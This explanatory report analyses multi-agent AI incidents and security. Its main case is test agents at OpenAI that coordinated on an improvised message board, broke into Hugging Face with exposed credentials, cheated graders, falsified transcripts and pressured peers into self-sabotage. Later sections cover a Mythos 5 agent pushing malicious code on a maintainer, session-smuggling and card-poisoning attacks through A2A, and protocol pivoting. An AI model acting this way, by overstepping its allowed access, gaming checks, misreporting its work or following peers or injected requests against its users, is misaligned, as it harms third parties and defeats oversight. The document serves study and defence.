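A provider can also block a whole category of dangerous requests whatever their purpose, so it doesn't have to work out what each part is for. According to Anderson, Claude Fable's classifiers are meant to do this in the highest-risk fields, but attackers may still be able to split tasks in other fields. He considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, highly vulnerable because they rely on refusals. When an attacker runs such a model on their own computers, no provider can see the whole task.

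## Agents that followed their peers: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and had given each one its own task. It had meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages and organised the attack themselves.

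Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in and the training that preceded it.

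### How the agents found one another

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

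The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared package store and see traces of one another's activity there. Agents had been leaving notes in this store since May. In the first note, an agent asked the others to upload a missing file it needed if they found it. In early July, heavy activity by agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the notes, and resumed the tests the next day.

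By 8 July, agents were leaving messages again. That evening, an agent that had decided its task was impossible started the main message board by asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Every agent that found the board could read all of it, so one post could reach hundreds of agents. In the *Agent Smith* simulation, each agent met one partner per round.

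### A false belief that no agent could test

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI used no such grader, but the agent that had started the board told a newcomer that the grading was strict, and hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways around it. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

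This resembles the imaginary contact list in the AI Village, except that agents on the board did correct some of their errors. When one agent predicted on thin evidence that many of the agents' virtual machines would soon restart, others quickly showed that it was wrong, since they only had to wait and see whether the machines restarted. They couldn't test the belief about grading this way, because OpenAI graded an agent only after its run had ended. Even a testable error could do some damage before anyone refuted it, as when agents brought their plans forward because of another mistaken forecast of restarts.

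### The coordinator and its assignments

The newcomer had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. It took over the first agent's notes and became the board's main coordinator. According to the notes, someone had already inspected a particular piece of code, so the coordinator decided not to inspect it again.

It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that it wrote about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active.

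The agents that received these assignments often delegated parts of them. In one project, the coordinator put several agents in charge of finding out how the grading worked and told them to recruit agents that had nearly used up their budgets. About half a dozen other agents then helped one recruit prepare its experiment. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

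Nobody had given the coordinator any authority. Other agents came across its messages in a listing they had opened with a tool, whereas the relayed requests in control-flow hijacking appear in the place of a user's instructions. METR suggests that agents on the board may have read one another's requests as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had collaborated with other agents during training, which could explain this.

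The agents also developed rules for working together, such as placing a "hold" on a shared resource or vetoing another agent's plan. They applied these rules unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. At least 19 agents published the keys for checking their signatures, but METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without verifying it. As with the tokens in the four-agent email experiment, even a verified signature couldn't show that an instruction was acceptable.

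### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, several agents agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent had no way to restore the original. Another agent volunteered to try to force its own machine to restart. It never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

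Recruiters could be insistent. One agent had promised to run a destructive experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost, that the results would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that continuity and fairness favoured going ahead. METR believes the agent decided to go ahead but hasn't confirmed this.

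The agents that made these sacrifices often gave up less than it seems. Many had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the imaginary grader would fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group, then decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. The false belief about grading therefore made agents more willing to take risks for the others.

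Not every agent put the group first. The agent that first proposed one kind of grading experiment set up its own version, then removed it minutes before submitting its work. It had decided that the group would learn too little to justify the risk to its score.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought its private datasets might show how the grading worked or contain solutions. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next day, another agent found and posted working credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet.

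Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, they were running their own commands on the servers. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

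METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Only about 58% of all 1,200 agents joined, presumably in part because many had finished before the attack started.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack therefore lost most of its force for reasons nobody has explained, rather than through a safeguard known to have worked.

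On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found files that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access to it. Because the shared storage had kept these files, the earlier agents didn't need to be running to affect the later ones. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

### Why agents joined

METR had a model label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

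| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning help | 21 |

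The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help them with their tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped only to find something new in other agents' records.

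Agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its peers' conduct as a reason to set aside a limit it had just acknowledged: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and called this malicious activity. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents didn't join the attack, but they may have had other reasons, such as working on their own tasks. A different agent continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it considered the ethical risk too great.

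Peers could also restrain one another. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but first it asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto prevented one harmful act, but the agents that discussed it were still using a system they had broken into.

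No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no way to do it, and a few reported problems to the message board instead. A simple reporting tool might have helped the agents that saw no way to reach a human, but those already trying to cheat would have had little reason to use it.

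### OpenAI's explanation: training with subagents

OpenAI trains its leading models to use an official collaboration tool to create a few subagents and exchange information with them. During this training, cooperating with other agents helps an agent earn a reward.

OpenAI believes that the models applied this lesson outside the setting where they learned it. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels even though the official tool was switched off. An agent would first write a note in a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself or to test what the system could do. Agents that found the note sometimes inferred that others were present and that they could collaborate. For example, an agent might leave its answer to question 12 and ask for the answer to question 19. Training then rewarded agents that collaborated successfully.

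To measure unauthorised communication, OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning from one training run that contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

The increase is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish it. Sharing answers is a form of cheating that raises an agent's score, so training could reward it whether or not the model had ever used the collaboration tool. OpenAI also says that the internal model was trained while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to use such boards from experience instead of generalising from the official tool. Telling these explanations apart would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the tool, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

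Anderson thinks the answer affects how worried people should be. If training with subagents explains most of the behaviour, developers know which part of training to change. He would be more worried if agents had learned unsanctioned cooperation as a general strategy for succeeding at difficult tasks.

OpenAI plans to train its models to be more careful with messages from unverified sources. An agent that distrusts its peers may resist a bad request from one of them, but it may also treat them worse. Anderson points to Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic added training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals in this test. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training.

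### Impossible tasks, persistence and rewarded cheating

The agents needed other reasons to look for the board in the first place, and the most obvious one is that many of their tasks were impossible or close to it. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests. These make up 22% of the total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Compared with any other task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

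(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but agents that attempted such a task had more reason to look for other methods. They also had more time to find the board, because an agent that solves its task can stop working.

That makes it hard to separate the effects of difficulty and persistence. OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep going, and some agents had far larger budgets than its public products offer. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board. Persistence is useful when a task has a legitimate solution that takes a long time to find. When there isn't one, a persistent agent keeps searching and eventually considers methods it should have ruled out.

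Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but its interface didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and again received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

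None of these three causes requires a message from another agent. An agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and a history of successful cheating might have tried to break into Hugging Face by itself. In May, during an earlier training run, one agent had already used a Hugging Face login exposed online to search for a missing file.

### Whether peers made the agents worse

OpenAI lists messages between peers among the causes of the incident and says these messages led models to deviate from their goal. The 90% participation rate seems to support this, but Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Their existing willingness to cheat, rather than the messages, may explain why so many joined the attack.

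This selection effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 20,000 agents are already inclined to cheat, and that 90% of these find the board, compared with 1% of the other 19,000. The board then has 900 agents inclined to cheat and 190 others. If all of the first group and none of the second join an attack, participation is 83%, even though no agent has influenced another. A high participation rate among agents on the board therefore can't establish peer influence without a comparison group. METR's transcripts can't provide one because almost all the agents they cover found the board.

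The timing is better evidence. The agents' inclinations didn't suddenly change on 11 July, but participation rose from 20% to over 90% within hours of the first successful break-in. Something on the board must have caused most of that increase, and the most likely cause is the working method that agents shared there. An agent that was willing to attack Hugging Face on 9 July but didn't know how could do so two days later because another agent had explained the method. If so, the board made the agents more capable and directed them to a common target, but didn't make them less ethical.

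Nearly all of the agents also ran on the same model, and copies of a model tend to respond to the same text in similar ways. This is why two copies can agree on a wrong reading of a contract. Copies that read the same post might therefore each decide to attack, regardless of what the others were doing, and to an observer this would look just like following the crowd.

The agents' own words suggest that peers also influenced some of them by making cheating seem justified, as with the agent that wrote "peers doing it". But an agent that has already decided to cheat may mention its peers only as an excuse, and models' written reasoning doesn't always show what drives their choices.

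The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are harder to explain by selection. An agent's inclination to cheat for a higher score does not explain why it would give up its score for strangers. Even if many volunteers thought they had little to lose, they could have spent their remaining time on their own tasks. Some agreed only after a recruiter pressured them. These experiments are the best evidence that messages changed what agents were trying to do, although they concern cheating on the test and not the attack on Hugging Face.

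Agents certainly copied harmless habits from one another. METR traced how they began to set up personal mailboxes on the board. One agent created a mailbox that nobody used. A few hours later, another agent, which seems to have had the same idea independently, created one that began to receive messages. The practice then spread. In its reasoning, one agent examined another's mailbox and decided to adopt what it called a new convention.

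An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks and randomly assign each agent to one of three boards: an empty one, one with a working attack method but no sign that anyone had used it, or one full of agents using that method. A difference between the last two groups would show the effect of the peers' example. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. Researchers could still run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

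The evidence so far suggests that the board greatly increased what the agents could do and directed hundreds of them at one target. There is weaker evidence that their peers made them more willing to do harm. The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters to a developer choosing a remedy. Isolating agents would prevent both effects, whereas training them to ignore bad examples would not stop an agent from using a shared method it was already willing to use.

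### The effect of the production harness

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the company uses in its products. The Codex prompt, for instance, encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

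A reduction of this size would be valuable, and it suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on the software and instructions around it. But the result comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to Codex in another. The comparison also changes the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which matters more.

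It's also unclear whether the effect would hold when agents communicate with their peers. Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 agents would compromise infrastructure, and a better prompt reduces this to 20. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use, so 20 could still be enough to give a large group a method. The prompt would prevent a repeat only if it also made the other agents unwilling to use that method. OpenAI doesn't report testing this with agents that could read a message board full of other agents' suggestions.

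OpenAI also says two of its other safeguards would have helped. The automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't recognise the significance of the messages when they dealt with the package store's failure a week later. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

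### What the investigators could and couldn't check

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, chose which data to provide and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some wording and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

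The data appear nearly complete for the agents on the main board. The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in their set of about 1,300 transcripts, although small parts of many transcripts were missing. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI's word is the only support for the explanation based on subagent training.

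The investigators also inherited risk from their own subagents. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further layers of subagents. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes, and they expect that others remain.

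GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and when it analysed transcripts it often took the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a misleading description, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might even have overstated the concern, partly because other attacking agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out.

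### Mythos 5 and other agents' accounts

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed a smaller case in its *Incident Report*. The institute had been running hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to its technical paper, which Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

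The tests consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent pressured an open-source project's volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it.

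Anderson adds that Mythos 5 agents coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. As at OpenAI, agents in supposedly separate tests found and used what others had left in a shared place, which at AISI was the public internet. An account made by one agent gave later agents an identity and permissions that nobody had granted them.

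The case shows that unsanctioned cooperation isn't limited to OpenAI's models or its training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models with subagents in a similar way, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, so the case neither supports nor undermines OpenAI's explanation. The selection problem also applies, because an agent that looks for other agents' accounts may already be willing to break the rules.

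Public reports of the AISI case don't describe anything like the coordinator, assignments or sacrifices on OpenAI's message board. An agent doesn't need to be persuaded to use another agent's account, and might treat it as just another tool it had found. A laboratory can prevent this within its own systems by erasing everything after each run, but it can't do the same on public websites, where accounts and repositories may stay available to any agent that finds them, including agents run by someone else.

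## Agents that belong to different organisations

OpenAI ran every agent on its message board, so it could stop them and read their transcripts afterwards. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own servers. Companies that connect their agents to other companies' agents are in a milder version of Hugging Face's position. Each can inspect and control its own agent, but for the other company's agent it has to rely on proof of identity, contracts and what it can learn from the messages.

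### How Agent2Agent works

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard, created by Google, that lets agents from different makers communicate. An agent uses A2A to ask another agent to do some work and return the result, whereas it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach a tool or a database (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). Both have belonged to the same industry foundation since August 2026.

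Version 1.0 of A2A defines four kinds of object, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent card is a file that identifies an agent and lists its abilities, its address and the login methods it accepts. A task has its own ID and a record of its progress. A message can contain text, raw data, a web address or structured data. An artifact is whatever a task produces.

Suppose a company's travel assistant has to book a flight through an airline's agent. It downloads the agent card from a standard address on the airline's website. The card lists flight booking as something the agent can do, and the assistant authenticates as the card specifies. It then sends a message requesting a seat to Sydney on Tuesday morning, and the airline's agent opens a task. If the airline's agent needs the class of travel, it sends a question, and the assistant replies within the same task. The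 assistant can check on the task or cancel it while it is in progress. When the booking is complete, the airline's agent returns the confirmation as an artifact.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The airline can therefore keep its methods private, but the company sees only the messages and the result, as an orchestrator does with a subagent, and can't open the other agent's logs if something goes wrong.

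Version 1.0 strengthened authentication. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists support for mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove who they are. It also lists newer forms of OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Version 1.0 also added a method for checking a digital signature on an agent card.

### What a verified identity leaves open

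A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The company would see the same valid signature if the airline's agent booked the wrong date, if the airline had instructed the agent to hide the cheapest seats, or if the agent had read a malicious page and was now following an attacker's instructions. In the TrustFork experiments, proving that subagents' labels were genuine slightly increased harm.

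Testing gives better evidence of competence. The company could send the airline's agent 50 practice bookings and check the results. But even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, and the airline could switch models the next day without changing its card.

An agent card can itself carry an attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* explains that a client agent reads cards to decide where to send work. If its harness puts a card's text straight into the model's context, the model may treat part of the description as an instruction and send the user's private data to an attacker. A signature doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can sign a malicious card with their own key.

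The security company Palo Alto Networks warns about cards that imitate those of well-known agents, and about agents that turn malicious after gaining others' trust. A client that knows whose key to expect should be able to detect an imitation by checking the card's signature, but it can't detect a change in an agent's behaviour this way, because the card may stay the same.

### Agent session smuggling

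In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it called agent session smuggling. A malicious partner agent uses an ongoing conversation to slip in requests unrelated to what the user wanted, and then returns the expected answer.

The researchers built two agents that communicated through A2A. The first was a financial assistant that had access to the user's portfolio and could buy shares. It delegated research to the second agent, which the researchers had made malicious. In both demonstrations, the user asked for market news and the financial assistant passed the request to the malicious agent.

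In the first, the research agent replied with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research agent claimed that the request needed more processing, and the financial assistant took four extra actions and bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. The user still received the news summary and, in an ordinary chat window, would probably have seen nothing else.

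A malicious agent can read each reply and adjust its next message, which a hostile web page can't do because its whole attack is written in advance. The financial assistant also can't refuse all questions, because agents need to ask each other questions to do their work. Palo Alto Networks says the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A and could work through any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation. The company considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

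The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Palo Alto Networks gives no success rate, and its researchers built both agents, including a share-buying tool that worked without the user's confirmation. A real brokerage would presumably have more checks. The researchers also assumed, for the purchase, that the attacker knew which tools the assistant had. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against such attacks, and it said it hadn't seen this one used outside its own tests. Newer models might resist it better, although *The Show-Up Attack* found that some 2026 orchestrators still accept a subagent's unsupported claims about what its job includes.

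Palo Alto Networks considers human approval the most effective defence, provided that the request reaches the user through a channel the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. Such a request would probably have stopped the purchase. Users approve most of what coding agents ask for, but they may pay more attention to an unexpected share order than to one of many routine commands. Approval is less practical against the first attack, because the user would have to review every answer the assistant gave.

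The company also recommends comparing each of the partner's requests with the user's original request and ending the session if the two diverge. Buying shares is clearly unrelated to a request for news. A question about which shares the user owns is harder to classify, because the answer could help the research agent choose relevant stories.

### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, several news sites reported on attacks that pass from one agent to another across different protocols. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher who publishes as Syed, calls this protocol pivoting. In his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), he argues that designers secured each protocol as if companies would use it alone. An attacker who gets in through one protocol can therefore exploit the trust between protocols to gain abilities that only another protocol provides.

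*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes an attack in four steps. An agent reads an injected instruction. It follows the instruction by using an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request as it would normally trust the first agent. Finally, the second agent interacts with an outside service on the first agent's behalf. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) notes that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

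The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* says Syed demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. It describes fixes by Google and Rapid7. A Google tool that connects agents to databases could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking where it led. Google fixed this flaw, which had a severity score of 8 out of 10, by restricting the addresses the tool could contact. In September, Rapid7 fixed a flaw with a score of 2.7.

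The Google fix closes a well-known type of flaw called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that outsiders can't reach. This flaw can be dangerous even with only one agent, and closing it doesn't change how much one agent trusts another. The fix is therefore good evidence that an injected instruction could have reached an internal service, but weak evidence that an attack has crossed several protocols inside a real company.

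Syed's own account is more cautious than the news reports. He tested his scanning tool on controlled setups that imitated the flaws, and left validating it on companies' working systems for later. He wrote this in June and may have done more testing since.

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about how the attack begins, since Syed's first step is an injected instruction, and stopping the injection would stop the rest. Trail of Bits took the same view of control-flow hijacking. The new name could still be useful if it leads companies to check how their protocols work together. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* compares the protocols to two guarded doors with an unwatched corridor between them.

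### Credentials that can only narrow

Applying least privilege to each handoff can limit pivoting, because the second agent doesn't receive all of the first agent's authority. When one company runs both agents, its harness can enforce this. If the agents belong to different companies, the request must include the limits in a credential that anyone can check.

A delegated credential lets its holder act on someone else's behalf. In a narrowing design, each agent can add limits before passing the credential on but can't remove limits that earlier agents set. The service that carries out the final action checks the whole chain of delegation.

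Suppose an employee asks the company's travel assistant to arrange a trip. The assistant delegates the flight to a travel agency's agent, which asks an airline's agent to book it.

| Agent | May book | Spending limit | Valid for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's assistant | Flights and hotels | $1,500 | 7 days |
| Travel agency's agent | Flights to Sydney | $900 | 1 day |
| Airline's agent | One named flight | $650 | 1 hour |

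If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the sets of actions allowed at each step, the airline's agent may do only what all three allow:

G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃

If an attacker takes over the travel agency's agent and makes it write a limit of $5,000 into the airline's credential, the payment service still refuses anything above $900, because that limit remains in the chain. The airline's agent can't book a hotel either, since the travel agency's agent never had permission to book one.

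Spending limits need another check. The travel agency's agent could give $650 credentials to two airlines. Each is below the $900 limit, but together they allow $1,300 of spending. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total of everything spent under the original credential.

Trent asks whose credential reaches the last system in a chain like this. If the travel agency's agent logs in to the payment service with the agency's own account, the service may treat the request as coming from a customer entitled to spend millions, and have no record of the employee's limits. The agency's agent would then be a confused deputy. According to Trent, software called a gateway can exchange credentials at each handoff, but only if the company configures it correctly.

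Narrowing a credential also can't prevent harm within its limits. The travel agency's agent could book an $890 flight when a suitable one costs $300, or falsely report that the cheaper flight is full. If it needs the employee's passport number, it could keep a copy after the credential expires.

A narrower credential for the research agent would not have prevented the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration either, because that agent never had permission to trade and instead persuaded the financial assistant to buy the shares. The assistant would have had to narrow its own permissions too, for example by giving up the ability to buy shares while it collected news. This is close to the rule David C endorses, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. If the user later wanted to trade on the news, the assistant would need the permission back and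 could still act on false information.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a mediating party such as a marketplace operator. In an open environment, no central body sets the rules, although participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily.

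The table applies these tiers to a case in which one agent causes a loss to another agent's owner. Reid and colleagues define the tiers by who has control, so the entries on compensation are an inference.

| | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can inspect | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation for its own agents, plus any shared logs | Each owner, for its own agent and the messages it receives |
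| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, or a mediator with the power to suspend it | The agent's owner; others can only block it |
| Who can compensate | The organisation | Whoever the agreement makes responsible | Whoever the injured party can find and successfully claim from |

An organisation can have full control and still not use it in time, as OpenAI's delay in stopping its test showed. It may also have less control than it appears to. Reid and colleagues treat a company that uses a vendor's model as deploying one agent jointly with the vendor, so the system still belongs to the first tier. But the company usually can't inspect how the vendor trained the model.

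When agents belong to different organisations, those organisations' interests can conflict. A seller's agent in a marketplace might exaggerate the seller's stock to win an order. If the marketplace suspends compromised agents, a seller also has a reason to hide a compromise. The marketplace could require sellers to keep logs and report incidents quickly, but it would need the right to check those logs and a harsher penalty than suspension for hiding an incident.

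The open tier is the hardest to inspect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a 2026 study of open-source components by Ox Security, which sells security software. Of the MCP servers in its results, 67% ran on their publishers' own machines, so outsiders couldn't verify the code. Of the servers it flagged as suspicious, 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw, so watching for sudden changes would have missed most of them. MCP servers provide tools and aren't necessarily agents, but an agent on someone else's machine is just as hard for an outsider to inspect.

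Blocking a bad agent in an open environment may not help for long, because its owner can create another under a new name. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are temporary. They argue that an identifiable person or organisation should answer for each agent's actions.

A company can misjudge which tier it is in. An insurer might build a chatbot for human customers and control every agent in its own system. If a customer then sends an OpenClaw agent to negotiate a claim, the chatbot is dealing with an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues say an organisation enters a higher tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, but in this example the customer's decision matters as much. They report that consumer agents have begun to use companies' services.

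### What standards and guidance require

The technical standards mainly cover how agents find, identify and communicate with one another. An A2A card tells the client how to authenticate, but even an authenticated partner can make a request that the client should refuse. Trent describes an authorisation method for MCP, based on OAuth 2.1, in which each credential works only for the service it was issued for. This helps prevent one service from reusing a credential at another, but it can't determine whether an agent's request serves its user.

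Syed says that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, which seems too strong given Trent's account of authorisation. Some of Syed's proposed rules would deal directly with flaws like Google's. A server would have to check an address when it connects, because the address may have changed since an earlier check, and it shouldn't follow redirects by default. Syed would also have servers limit tools to the folders they need and record who made each call.

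These proposals appear in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 3 December 2026. It covers protocol pivoting in much less depth than individual servers because it leaves movement between protocols for further study.

Reid and colleagues refer companies to official guidance published in 2026 by Singapore's IMDA and by the Australian Signals Directorate with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They also recommend a list of the top ten risks for agents from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. They present all of these as guidance on single agents, which companies should follow before connecting agents to one another. A company can use it to secure its own agent, but it can't make a partner do the same unless their contract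 requires it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity and methods for testing multi-agent systems among the remaining gaps.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Suppose the ten shares in Unit 42's demonstration lose a total of $400 in value before the user notices the purchase. The user might claim the money from the brokerage that runs the financial assistant, because its agent placed the order. The brokerage could blame the firm that runs the research agent, which might reply that an attacker had taken over its agent through a web page. The company that developed the model could also face questions about why the assistant obeyed the research agent.

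Investigators may find it difficult to establish what happened. Both firms would have a record of the messages, but only the research firm could show what its agent had read before sending them. Reid and colleagues add that some failures result from the interaction between agents, so investigators may find that no single agent was at fault.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, the companies that deploy agents, providers of tools and outside services, and users. This reasonably describes who can help prevent an attack, but it leaves open how to divide a loss among them.

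How losses are divided affects how much each party spends on prevention. Suppose the brokerage could add a confirmation step for $40 per customer per year and avoid $100 in expected losses. If it pays for all the losses, adding the step saves it a net $60. If it pays for only a fifth, it spends $40 to save $20, so it has a financial reason to leave the step out even though customers and the other firms would be better off with it.

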